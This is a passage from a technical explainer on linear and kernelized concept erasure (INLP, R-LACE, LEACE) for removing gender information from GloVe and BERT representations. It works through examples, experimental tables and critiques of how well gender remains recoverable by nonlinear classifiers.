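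Deleting that direction moves the female points to (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) and the male points to (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The averages are now (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so a linear predictor can still predict gender better than a constant can. INLP needs another round, which deletes the diagonal, the only direction left. But the original averages were (0, 1) and (0, −1), so deleting the second coordinate would have equalised them in one step and kept the first coordinate, which is unrelated to gender here.

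The R-LACE paper makes the same point for linear regression. The best regressor is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the representations, while the direction to delete is Xᵀy. The two directions generally differ when the coordinates are correlated or have unequal variances.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) identifies a further problem with SVMs, which INLP often uses. An SVM looks for the widest gap between two classes, so when a hyperplane separates them, only the points nearest the gap determine its direction. The paper's alternative, Mean Projection, removes the direction between the class means, μ₁ − μ₀. It linearly guarded gender in one projection, whereas INLP needed 10 to 15. Belrose and colleagues later showed that their theorem guarantees this result.

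INLP did better than Mean Projection on two of three WEAT tests and on word similarity. To test whether INLP's extra directions carried more gender information, Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied random projections after Mean Projection and got the same improvements. At least some of INLP's apparent benefit therefore comes from deleting directions of any kind.

The extra deletions add up when a label has many values. Belrose and colleagues used both INLP and LEACE to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. After twenty rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than chance. LEACE removed 17. The INLP procedure therefore explains the "dozens to hundreds" of gender directions better than the structure of gender does.

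### Changing the vectors as little as possible

Many linear maps send μ₁ − μ₀ to zero. LEACE is the one that moves the vectors the least, measured by the average squared distance. For a two-valued label, and with an invertible covariance matrix Σ, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ,

where δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ is the average of all the vectors. The fraction is the score of a linear probe with weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. LEACE multiplies δ by that score and subtracts the result from x. It thus reads gender along the best direction for a linear probe but moves the vector along the difference of averages, which are the two directions that Sadeghi and Becker compared for probing and steering.

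In the example with four points, the probe's score is the second coordinate minus the first. LEACE subtracts this score from the second coordinate, which turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₁). The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting the second coordinate to zero. The change is smaller because the first coordinate partly predicts the second, so it is a closer replacement than zero. The general formula, for labels with any number of values, rescales the vectors so that every direction has the same variance, projects them orthogonally, and then undoes the rescaling.

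### What equal averages leave behind

In the earlier example with the squared coordinate, a linear cut-off beat guessing and a nonlinear rule made no mistakes, even though the two groups had equal averages. A similar example shows how this fits with the theorem. Suppose class A lies at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and class B at (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), all equally likely. The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which differ only in the first coordinate, so we delete it. Class A is left with the values 1 and −1, and class B with 3 and −3. Both classes now average zero, and the best logistic predictor gives every point a probability of one half. But the square of the remaining coordinate is 1 for class A and 9 for class B, which separates them perfectly.

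Labelling a point B when its remaining coordinate exceeds 2 classifies three of the four points correctly (75%). But the theorem concerns loss. The score x₂ − 2, which uses the same cut-off, has an average logistic loss of 1.42, compared with 0.69 for the constant, because the point at −3 is far on the wrong side of the cut-off.

An adversary trained by logistic regression would therefore predict a constant and get 50% accuracy, even though a better cut-off exists. So near-chance accuracy in these experiments does not rule out a better linear classifier.

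The gap between loss and accuracy can be much larger in high dimensions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proved that for some sets of n points in d dimensions, a linear classifier makes at most on the order of n/d mistakes after any single projection. With 15,000 words and 300 dimensions, that could be a few dozen mistakes. They also designed a projection based on the Tukey median, a centre less sensitive to outliers than the average. Its worst case is close to the best possible, but they didn't test it because it requires too much computation for word vectors.

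*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives another reason not to equate loss with accuracy. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 51% makes no mistakes, but with balanced labels its loss is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 for guessing. A representation can therefore be almost perfectly guarded as measured by loss even when a classifier can predict every label from it.

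For gender in GloVe, the larger gap is between linear and nonlinear classifiers. After R-LACE deleted one direction, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel and a small neural network each predicted gender with over 90% accuracy, and in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* a neural network recovered it about 97% of the time. The deleted direction contained everything that linear predictors could use to lower their loss, but far from all the gender information in the vectors. This is strong evidence against the removal claim for that direction, but weaker evidence against it for linear subspaces in general, because R-LACE and INLP are designed to stop only linear classifiers from predicting gender. A different subspace of moderate size might work better against nonlinear ones. To stop every classifier, an erasure method must make the vectors statistically independent of the label, a much stronger condition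 than equal class averages.

### Gender in biographies

R-LACE and LEACE have also been useful for contextual representations. Both papers used a dataset of short online biographies, each labelled with a binary gender and a profession, and represented each biography by BERT's vector for the [CLS] token, which is added at the start of the text. The results for R-LACE and INLP on a BERT model without further training are below. The true-positive gap is the difference between how often a profession classifier correctly identifies women and men in a given profession, combined over all professions. The last column is the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women.

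| Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | True-positive gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% | 0.145 | 0.813 |
| R-LACE, 1 | 52.48% | 78.86% | 0.109 | 0.680 |
| R-LACE, 100 | 52.77% | 77.28% | 0.102 | 0.615 |
| INLP, 1 | 98.98% | 79.09% | 0.137 | 0.816 |
| INLP, 100 | 53.21% | 71.94% | 0.099 | 0.604 |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.52% accuracy. Removing one direction found by R-LACE lowered a linear classifier's gender accuracy to that level and barely affected profession prediction. INLP's first direction came from a classifier that predicted gender almost perfectly, but deleting that direction lowered gender accuracy by only a third of a percentage point. By the time INLP had removed gender, profession accuracy had fallen by seven points.

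Removing gender improved fairness less than one might expect. In a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, R-LACE lowered the accuracy of predicting gender from 96.89% to 54.59%, but the correlation with the share of women fell only from 0.810 to 0.794.

LEACE made a small change to the vectors that reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to chance, and it ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, the true-positive gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and the correlation from 0.867 to 0.392. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, while accuracy improved only to 78.1%. The refitted classifier still treated women and men differently, even though the average vectors for the two genders were equal.

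### A later classifier can recover gender

Erasure is often a step before another task, such as predicting a profession. Researchers had assumed that if the later classifier is linear, no one could recover the erased label from its predictions. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell proved a version of this for later classifiers with two classes, in a simplified setting where predicted probabilities take only two values. A two-class linear classifier applies one cut-off to a linear score, so guessing gender from its answer amounts to using a linear classifier on the erased vectors, and erasure already limits how well such a classifier can predict gender.

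The assumption fails with more classes. Suppose male vectors fill the upper-right and lower-left quarters of a plane, female vectors fill the other two, and both groups have the same average. A classifier with the four weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) predicts a different class for each quarter, so anyone who sees the predicted class knows the gender. Each score is a linear function of the vector, but picking the highest of four scores is not linear.

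Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the BERT biographies after applying R-LACE. Classifiers trained to distinguish between two professions leaked little about gender across 15 random pairs. They then trained classifiers with more classes to reveal gender through the predicted class, and 4 to 8 classes were enough to recover almost all of it. These classes did not correspond to professions, so the result is a worst case and doesn't measure what an ordinary profession classifier leaks. A language model's output layer also chooses the highest of many linear scores, one for each possible next word, so linear erasure just before that layer does not guarantee that the chosen word is independent of gender.

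### Gender can remain within each profession

Gender can be linearly unpredictable across a whole dataset but still predictable within a subset, such as nurses, the example *Null It Out* gives. In its experiments on biographies, the paper therefore trained each INLP classifier on people from a single randomly chosen profession.

He and colleagues proved that the problem is unavoidable when the label to erase is associated with the task. Suppose there are two professions. Let q be the share of people in profession 1, and for each profession j let mⱼ be its average vector, ρⱼ its share of women and cⱼ the covariance between vector and gender among its members. Then

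Cov(x, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

Linear erasure makes the left side zero. If the professions still differ in their average vectors and in their shares of women, the last term is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero, and gender remains linearly readable within at least one profession.

For example, take equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, with men making up 80% of the surgeons and 20% of the nurses. Let the first coordinate be 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and the second 1 for men and −1 for women. The difference between the male and female averages is then proportional to (0.6, 1). Once we delete it, the only information left is the first coordinate minus 0.6 times the second:

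| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **Surgeons** | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| **Nurses** | −1.6 | −0.4 |

Men and women now both average zero, so the erasure has succeeded by the usual standard. But anyone who knows a person's profession can still determine their gender perfectly with a single cut-off. Deleting only the second coordinate would have prevented this. It would leave the profession, from which one could still guess gender correctly 80% of the time, but no other information about gender. He and colleagues built a variant of LEACE on this principle, which removes the differences within each task group and leaves the association between groups.

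They tested both methods on hospital X-rays, predicting a collapsed lung while hiding whether a chest tube was present. When they fitted LEACE to the same images that the attacker saw, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still reached an AUROC of 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. With their variant, the figures were 0.502 and 0.483. In the main experiment, where they fitted the erasure on separate images, LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, while the variant lowered it only to 0.865.

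The linear leak in the X-rays was small, but it could be quite different in text representations. The same algebra applies to biographies, where gender and profession are strongly associated. It may help explain why the true-positive gap rose again after Belrose and colleagues refitted their classifier, because that gap compares women and men within the same profession.

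## Testing whether one kernel space holds all gender information

Deleting one direction from GloVe vectors stops linear classifiers from predicting gender, but nonlinear classifiers can still predict it. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore tried deleting a direction in kernel feature spaces, which can remove a curved pattern from the original vectors.

The exhaustive RKHS hypothesis is that there is a single kernel feature space in which gender can be removed so completely that no classifier recovers it. Suppose the features of a degree-2 polynomial kernel contain all the gender information in a word vector. If we delete gender there, an RBF classifier should fail too. We can test this consequence of the hypothesis by erasing gender with one kernel and checking whether a different classifier can still recover it.

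This test can't disprove the hypothesis, because the hypothesis is only that a suitable kernel exists. Ravfogel and colleagues tried 29 settings of five kinds of kernel, plus two mixtures, and an untested kernel might still work. But the kernels they tried are standard, so the failure of all 31 would make the hypothesis much less useful in practice, even if it were true.

### What the labels measure

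Ravfogel and colleagues used the male-biased and female-biased words from *Null It Out*, leaving out the neutral ones. They represented each word by its 300-dimensional GloVe vector, scaled to length 1, and divided the 15,000 words into 7,350 for training, 3,150 for development and 4,500 for testing.

Every kernel classifier tested was more than 99% accurate before erasure. This is not very informative, because the labels only record whether a word lies towards the "he" end or the "she" end of the line between those two words.

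Accuracy after erasure is more informative. Once the component that linear classifiers rely on is gone, an adversary has to predict from the rest of the vector which end of the he–she line the word came from. If words about football were mostly at one end and words about knitting at the other, the adversary could do this from the topic alone, without any trace of the pronouns. High accuracy therefore means that a word's position on the line is strongly associated with its other properties, but not necessarily that the vectors contain a second code for gender.

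The choice of words also makes gender easier to recover. The 15,000 words come from the two extremes of the 150,000 that *Null It Out* ranked. Words in the middle would be harder to classify, so accuracy on this dataset doesn't measure how well a classifier could do on ordinary words. The comparison between erasure methods is still fair, since they were all tested on the same words and labels.

### Deleting a direction in feature space

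The method is a kernel version of R-LACE, in which a projection and a linear classifier are trained against each other. Both now operate on the features Φ(x) instead of x. If the feature space has infinitely many dimensions, we can't write down a direction by listing its coordinates, but Ravfogel and colleagues proved that it is enough to consider weighted sums of the training words' features. The deleted direction is then w = Σᵢ αᵢΦ(xᵢ) and the classifier's weight vector is θ = Σᵢ βᵢΦ(xᵢ), so each can be specified with one number per training word.

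To delete w from a word z, we subtract the component of Φ(z) along w. The classifier's score for what remains is

θᵀΦ(z) − (wᵀΦ(z))(θᵀw) / (wᵀw).

Every product here is a sum of kernel values. If K is the table of similarities between training words and k(z) is the list of z's similarities to them, the score becomes

βᵀk(z) − (αᵀk(z))(βᵀKα) / (αᵀKα).

Ravfogel and colleagues did not run the game in this form. They calculated that one evaluation over N training words takes on the order of N⁴ steps, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ for 7,350 words. That count assumes a separate N × N table for every pair of words. Computing Kα once and reusing it, as the formula above allows, reduces this to about N² steps, so speed looks like a smaller obstacle than they suggested. Their other reason for changing the method was that the search over α is not convex, so an algorithm that improves α in small steps can get stuck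 at a poor solution.

Their remedy was the Nyström approximation, which replaces the kernel's features with a short list of ordinary numbers. It picks some training words as landmarks and describes every word by its similarities to them:

Φ̃(x) = [κ(x, x₁), …, κ(x, x_L)] K_L^(−1/2).

Here L is the number of landmarks and K_L is the table of similarities among them. Multiplying by K_L^(−1/2) makes the dot product of two landmarks' new features exactly equal to their kernel value. For other words the match is approximate. With a single landmark and a Gaussian kernel, K_L is 1. If word x has a similarity of 0.9 to the landmark and word y has 0.8, the approximate similarity between x and y is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, whatever their true similarity. More landmarks give a better approximation.

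With 1,024 landmarks, the error in the table of kernel values was at most 0.5% for every kernel. The approximation is therefore accurate overall, but it could still lose information about gender. A degree-3 polynomial kernel on 300 coordinates has about 4.6 million features, and 1,024 numbers can reproduce its larger patterns while losing many small ones, some of which could be associated with the gender label.

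The rest of this stage applies R-LACE, including its search over the Fantope, to vectors with 1,024 coordinates. The researchers ran the game for 35,000 steps on batches of 256 words and kept the projection that most reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the development words. This projection deleted one direction. A new linear classifier trained on the remaining features was 50.59% accurate, compared with 50.58% for always guessing the more common label.

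A linear classifier on a kernel's features is a kernel classifier on the original vectors, so the erasure worked against classifiers that use the same kernel. But by the theorem behind LEACE, deleting one direction from the feature space can always achieve this for a two-valued label, so the 50.59% result shows only that the optimisation worked.

### Getting back to ordinary vectors

An adversary with a different kernel takes ordinary word vectors as input, so it can't use the erased features. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires pre-images, which are vectors whose features match the erased ones.

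An exact pre-image usually doesn't exist. For two coordinates, the degree-2 polynomial kernel has the features (1, √2·x₁, √2·x₂, x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂). For x = (1, 2), the fifth feature is 4. If we set it to 0 and keep the others, the third feature still implies that x₂ = 2, but the fifth implies that x₂ = 0, so no vector has all six features.

Vargas and Cotterell mostly avoided this problem by correcting similarities between words. Ravfogel and colleagues instead trained a neural network f to turn each original vector x into an approximate pre-image f(x), also with 300 coordinates. The network has two hidden layers, of 512 and 300 units, and adds its output to the original vector, so it only needs to learn what to change. Training minimised

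‖PΦ̃(x) − Φ̃(f(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ̃(f(x))‖²,

where P is the projection found by the game. The first term is small when the new vector's features match the erased features. The second is small when the new vector has nothing left along the deleted direction.

The erased features PΦ̃(x) have no component along the deleted direction, so by the Pythagorean theorem the first term already includes all of the second. Adding the second term doubles the penalty for gender information that survives in that direction, relative to the penalty for changing anything else.

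The pre-images' features differed from the erased features by 1.81% on average, ranging from 0.45% to 7.95% across kernels and runs. Whether a 2% error is small depends on how large the gender component was. The researchers assumed that gender is "not very salient" in the original vectors, so they had the network add a correction to its input. If the deleted component accounts for only a few per cent of a vector's features, a 2% error could leave much of it in place.

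Ravfogel and colleagues then trained new adversaries on the pre-images of the training words and tested them on the pre-images of the test words. The adversaries were SVMs with the exact kernels rather than the Nyström approximation, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. They ran the whole procedure four times for each setting.

### Attacks with the same kernel

They first attacked each set of pre-images with the kernel and settings that had produced it. The averages for each kind of kernel hide large differences between settings:

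| Kernel | Number of settings | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 18 | 0.59 | 0.49, 0.93 |
| RBF | 3 | 0.69 | 0.49, 0.89 |
| Laplace | 3 | 0.75 | 0.62, 0.88 |
| Linear | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Sigmoid | 4 | 0.49 | 0.49, 0.49 |

For the RBF kernel, accuracy was 0.49 with γ = 0.1, 0.68 with γ = 0.15 and 0.89 with γ = 0.2. Accuracy for the Laplace kernel also rose with γ, from 0.62 to 0.77 to 0.88. The polynomial kernel has the form (γxᵀy + α)ᵈ, where d is the degree. Its accuracy was 0.49 for all six settings with γ = 0.05. With γ = 0.15, it was about 0.55 for degree 2 and between 0.88 and 0.93 for degree 3.

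After the deletion in feature space, linear classifiers there did no better than guessing, so the recovery of gender in the worst of these cases must have come from a later step. The pre-image network is an obvious candidate, although settings with worse pre-images did not have noticeably worse protection. Ravfogel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between the network's error and the adversary's accuracy across settings. Overall error may be the wrong measure, since a network can match most features well and still miss the few that matter for gender.

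Alternatively, the adversaries may have become stronger as γ rose. For vectors of length 1, the RBF kernel is nearly linear when γ is small. At γ = 0.1, the squared term in its expansion in powers of the dot product is at most a tenth of the linear term. As γ increases, the classifier can fit curved boundaries more easily. The low accuracy at γ = 0.1 might then be due more to a weak adversary than to successful erasure.

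The repeated accuracy of 0.49 is further evidence for this. Nine polynomial settings, one RBF setting and all four sigmoid settings had this accuracy, with almost no variation between runs. A classifier that gives every word the same label would produce this pattern. An SVM can behave this way when it cannot find a useful boundary with its features and penalties, even if a better classifier could. To tell whether the erasure removed the gender information or the classifiers were too weak to find it, one would need to test the same weak kernels on the linearly erased vectors. If an RBF adversary with γ = 0.1 failed on those too, erasing with the RBF kernel would have added no protection.

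### Attacks with other classifiers

In the main test of the exhaustive RKHS hypothesis, the researchers attacked every set of pre-images with the same six adversaries. Four were SVMs with settings not used for erasure: an RBF kernel and a Laplace kernel, both with γ = 0.3, a degree-3 polynomial kernel with γ = 0.5, and a sigmoid kernel with γ = 0.01. The other two were a linear SVM and the neural network. The table shows the range of results across all settings of each erasing kernel.

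| Kernel used for erasure | RBF | Polynomial | Laplace | Sigmoid | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.49 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.97 |
| RBF | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.49 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.97 |
| Laplace | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.97 |
| Sigmoid | 0.92–0.94 | 0.98 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.49 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.97 |
| Linear | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
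| Learned mixture | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Uniform mixture | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.97 |

No kernel protected against all the adversaries, or even against adversaries using the same kernel with different parameters. After erasure with a degree-3 polynomial kernel (γ = 0.05, α = 0.8), an adversary with the same settings was 49% accurate, but a degree-3 polynomial adversary with γ = 0.5 was 98% accurate on the same vectors. Erasing with an RBF kernel at γ = 0.1 reduced a matching adversary's accuracy to 49%, but an RBF adversary with γ = 0.3 reached 96%.

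Whichever kernel was used for erasure, the neural network still recovered gender from 97% of the test words. That figure may understate how much gender information remained, because Ravfogel and colleagues used a scikit-learn network only slightly larger than the library's default, which has one hidden layer of 100 units. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* describes that default as a weak adversary that makes erasure look better than it is. But a stronger adversary could improve only a little on 97%.

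Ravfogel and colleagues tried to cover several kernels at once with mixtures, which are weighted averages of kernels. They tried equal weights and weights learned from the data by an algorithm called EasyMKL, and neither mixture did better than a single kernel. This is probably the most discouraging result for the exhaustive hypothesis, because a richer space was the natural thing to try next. A weighted average of kernels is itself a kernel, and its feature space includes the features of every kernel in the average, so one might expect it to protect against more adversaries.

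The results in the table depend almost entirely on the adversary and very little on the erasing kernel. The row for linear erasure is nearly identical to the rows for polynomial, RBF and Laplace erasure, so by this test, erasing in those kernel feature spaces worked no better than deleting a direction from the original vectors. Only the sigmoid kernel did noticeably better against the RBF and Laplace adversaries, by two to four percentage points, and it did worse against the linear one.

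The linear adversary's average accuracy was between 0.54 and 0.65, depending on the type of kernel used for erasure. The nonlinear erasures therefore removed most of the gender information a linear classifier could use, but less than linear erasure did. Linear erasure still left an accuracy of 0.54, probably because the pre-image network put a little gender information back. A linear kernel doesn't need a pre-image, because the projected vector is already an ordinary vector, and R-LACE without one reduced accuracy to almost 0.50 on the same words.

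The sigmoid adversary scored 0.49 in every row. Ravfogel and colleagues were surprised that this kernel seemed weaker than the linear one. The kernel is tanh(γxᵀy + α), and with γ = 0.01 and α = 0, its values for vectors of length 1 all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. An SVM penalises large weights, but it would need very large ones to separate words using such small values. Before erasure, the two groups were so far apart that the classifier could still separate them. Afterwards, it may have given every word the same label. If so, its scores should not count as evidence that protection transferred.

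*Kernelized Concept Erasure* overstates one of these results in its introduction. It reports that a kernel classifier can still predict gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure, and calls this concrete evidence that gender is encoded nonlinearly. In the table, the kernel adversaries other than the sigmoid reach between 93% and 98% after linear erasure. The 99% figure matches their accuracy before any erasure. The argument still holds, since 98% is also far above guessing.

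It is less clear that the result shows gender is "encoded nonlinearly", because before erasure a linear classifier could predict the label as well as any other classifier. An earlier version of the paper described the gender information more exactly, as linearly separable but also represented nonlinearly. The nonlinear part becomes detectable only after erasure removes the linear part.

### Word associations and other information

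Ravfogel and colleagues also ran WEAT on the pre-images, using male and female names. For artistic and scientific words, the effect size fell from 1.56 to about 0.74, and the choice of kernel made almost no difference. Every polynomial setting gave a value between 0.73 and 0.75, the Laplace and sigmoid kernels gave values from 0.67 to 0.78, and linear erasure gave 0.74. The other two tests had similar results, with the effect size falling from 1.69 to about 0.72 for career and family words and from 1.56 to about 0.78 for mathematics and art.

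WEAT does not distinguish an erasure that stops an adversary with the same kernel from predicting gender from one that doesn't. In the degree-3 polynomial settings with γ = 0.15, such an adversary could still predict gender with about 90% accuracy, compared with 49% in those with γ = 0.05, but the WEAT scores were the same. WEAT compares cosines, which are a linear measure of similarity once the vectors have length 1, and linear erasure alone produced the whole improvement in WEAT scores.

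The improvement was also only partial, since an effect size of 0.74 is nearly half the original. The p-values after erasure were mostly between 0.06 and 0.10, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but WEAT's word lists are so short that even a sizeable association may not be statistically significant.

The erasure did little damage to the vectors' other information. SimLex-999 contains human similarity ratings for 999 word pairs. The correlation between those ratings and the cosines of the word vectors was 0.400 before erasure and between 0.387 and 0.396 afterwards. Most words in a random sample also kept the same nearest neighbours. "Boat" was still closest to "cruise", "ship" and "fishing", but the neighbours of "gender" changed from "sexual", "male" and "age" to "male", "differences" and "age".

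Together with the transfer table, these results are consistent with the vectors hardly changing and most of the gender information remaining. Taken alone, the results suggest that the operation removed gender and preserved everything else, but a similarity test cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

Kernel erasure did more damage to BERT representations used to predict people's professions, lowering accuracy from 76.93% to 74.19%. In the linear experiments with R-LACE, deleting one direction from a BERT model without further training lowered accuracy by about a third of a percentage point, though the two experiments are not strictly comparable because their starting accuracies differ. Any method that removes gender should also lower accuracy somewhat, because many professions have far more men than women or the reverse, so gender helps predict them.

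### What the paper concluded, in two versions

The paper has two versions, and their abstracts present different conclusions from the experiment. In the abstract of the first, *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues called the division between linear and nonlinear models "overly simplistic" and reported that they had not found a single kernel space that exclusively contains all the information about gender. The official conference record and the summary on Ravfogel's website still carry this title and abstract.

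Ravfogel and colleagues renamed the final version *Kernelized Concept Erasure* and dropped the remark about linear and nonlinear models from its abstract. In the new abstract, they report that they could stop specific nonlinear adversaries from predicting the concept, but that the protection does not transfer to different ones. They conclude that exhaustively erasing a nonlinearly encoded concept is still an open problem.

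The final wording better describes the experiment, which measured whether protection against one classifier extended to another. It also avoids a possible misreading of the first abstract, that the difference between linear and nonlinear classifiers doesn't matter. That difference is the largest in the transfer table. After most of the erasures, the linear adversary classified fewer than 62% of the words correctly, while the neural network classified 97% correctly. The point of the first abstract was that nonlinear classifiers are not a single category, and an erasure that defeats one may do little against another.

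The first wording has the advantage of stating only that the researchers did not find a suitable kernel space. The final introduction makes the stronger claim that gender is not exclusively encoded in the space of any one kernel. Thirty-one attempts cannot establish that, because each deleted a single direction and relied on an approximate mapping back to ordinary vectors. Later researchers have mostly adopted the narrower conclusion. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which proposes a different method based on matching the groups' distributions, lists kernel erasure among the earlier approaches and describes the general problem as still largely open.

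## Why gender removed in one kernel space stays readable in another

After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender with each of 31 kernels, a degree-3 polynomial classifier could still predict it for 98% of the test words. They attributed this to different kernels defining different features. Later researchers argued that the method removes too little even from its own feature space. The neural network that turned erased features back into word vectors may also have reintroduced gender. All three explanations could be partly right, and each fits some results better than others.

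### Different features, or different weights?

Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out that changing a kernel, or just its settings, changes the features it computes. For example, they wrote that a degree-2 polynomial kernel doesn't include all the features of a linear one. So deleting the direction that predicts gender in one feature space may not stop a classifier that uses other features from predicting gender.

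That is true of the kernel (xᵀy)², whose features are all products of two coordinates. But the polynomial kernels in their experiment also had a constant α:

(γxᵀy + α)² = γ²(xᵀy)² + 2αγ·xᵀy + α².

The middle term is the linear kernel multiplied by 2αγ, so if α is above zero, the features include every coordinate of x multiplied by √(2αγ). Ravfogel and colleagues set α to 0.8, 1 or 1.2. They make an exception in a footnote for vectors that all share a fixed coordinate. Adding α has the same effect as giving every vector an extra coordinate of √(α/γ), so the exception covers all 18 of their polynomial kernels.

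If two groups have the same average on every feature of a polynomial kernel, they also have the same average on its linear features. Polynomial erasure should therefore also keep a linear classifier from predicting gender, and it mostly did, with accuracies between 0.52 and 0.61.

When the adversary uses another polynomial kernel, its success is harder to explain by missing features. All degree-3 kernels with positive γ and α have the same features, products of up to three coordinates, and differ only in how they weight those features. A linear rule can compensate for the weights, so if the group averages match for one of these kernels, they match for all of them. Yet an adversary with γ = 0.5 and α = 0.3 predicted gender with 98% accuracy after erasure with a kernel that had γ = 0.05 and α = 0.8.

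The weights themselves may explain this. The table gives the coefficient of each power of xᵀy in the two kernels.

| Term | Erasing kernel (γ = 0.05, α = 0.8) | Adversary (γ = 0.5, α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.512 | 0.027 |
| xᵀy | 0.096 | 0.135 |
| (xᵀy)² | 0.006 | 0.225 |
| (xᵀy)³ | 0.000125 | 0.125 |

For a vector of length 1, xᵀx = 1, so each column adds up to the squared length of its feature vector. In the erasing kernel, the quadratic and cubic features together make up 1% of that total. The pre-image network learned to match features weighted this way, so it could get the quadratic and cubic ones wrong with almost no increase in its loss. The result would be close to linear erasure, but the adversary's kernel weights the quadratic features more heavily than the linear ones.

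In all 18 polynomial settings, the quadratic term has less than a fifth of the linear term's weight, which may explain why polynomial and linear erasure had nearly identical results. This explanation is an inference from the formulas, and the paper does not test it.

Missing features are a better explanation when the kernel used for erasure lacks features the adversary uses. A linear kernel has no quadratic features, so linear erasure cannot target a quadratic pattern. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels also define different features from the polynomial kernels, so the original explanation may be partly right for them.

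### Nonlinear patterns in the same feature space

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) argued in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that kernel erasure is still linear erasure, carried out on different features. It prevents linear classifiers from recovering gender from those features, but a nonlinear classifier using the same features may still succeed. They wrote that the method would guarantee independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian.

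The Gaussian case is special because averages and covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely. If two Gaussian groups have the same covariances, giving them the same average makes their distributions identical. Polynomial features cannot be jointly Gaussian, because some of them determine others, as x determines x².

Two classes can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart, as an example with single numbers shows. Class A consists of √5 and −√5, and class B of 1, −1, 3 and −3. The classes are equally common, and so are the values within each class.

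| Average of | x | x² | x³ | x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Class B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 41 |

These averages of powers are called moments. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a review, explains that the average features of a linear kernel record only the first moment, while those of a polynomial kernel of degree p record all moments up to the p-th. For the degree-2 kernel, *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) gives the squared distance between two groups' average features as

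2‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + ‖M_A − M_B‖²,

where μ is a group's average vector and M is the matrix of its average products of coordinates. In the example both terms are zero.

So polynomial kernels of degree 1, 2 or 3 find no difference between the average features of A and B. By the theorem in *LEACE*, the class is already linearly guarded in those feature spaces, and there is no direction of average difference to delete. (As before, this limits loss rather than accuracy. The rule x² > 7 still classifies 75% of cases correctly.) A degree-4 classifier can compute

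(x² − 5)² = x⁴ − 10x² + 25,

which is 0 for everything in A and 16 for everything in B. This rule is linear in the degree-4 features, but it is also a nonlinear rule on x², which is a degree-2 feature. The degree-2 space therefore contains enough information to separate the classes perfectly, although no linear rule there can do it.

Erasing with a degree-4 kernel would not solve the problem. The average features differ only in x⁴, so deleting that feature makes the averages equal. But x remains, and a classifier can compute x⁴ from it.

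Something similar probably happens with real word vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues computed 1,024 features from 300 coordinates and deleted one direction. The remaining 1,023 dimensions should usually be enough to reconstruct the original vector, and a linear classifier predicted gender from the original vectors with over 99% accuracy. Training a neural network directly on the erased features would have tested this, but they report only a linear classifier there. A neural network can take any list of numbers as input, whereas an adversary with a different kernel needs ordinary word vectors.

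The label in the example with A and B depends on higher moments than gender seems to in these word vectors. After linear erasure, a degree-3 polynomial classifier still predicted gender with 98% accuracy, so we need not assume that the remaining gender information lies in fourth or higher moments.

### What the conversion put back

Linear classifiers could not predict gender better than chance from the features after erasure, but once those features were converted to ordinary vectors, some adversaries with the same kernel and settings were about 90% accurate. A difference between kernels cannot explain this, since the kernels were the same. A nonlinear rule on the features cannot explain it either, because a kernel classifier is linear in its own feature space. The remaining possible causes are the pre-image network and the use of 1,024 features that only approximate the exact kernels the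 adversaries used.

For the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, a perfect conversion back to a word vector is impossible for any word that the deletion changes. Both kernels give every vector a similarity of 1 to itself, so every word vector's features have length 1. If a word's component along the deleted direction is 0.6, the features left after the deletion have length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. Any vector the network outputs has features of length 1, so they can't match the features left after the deletion.

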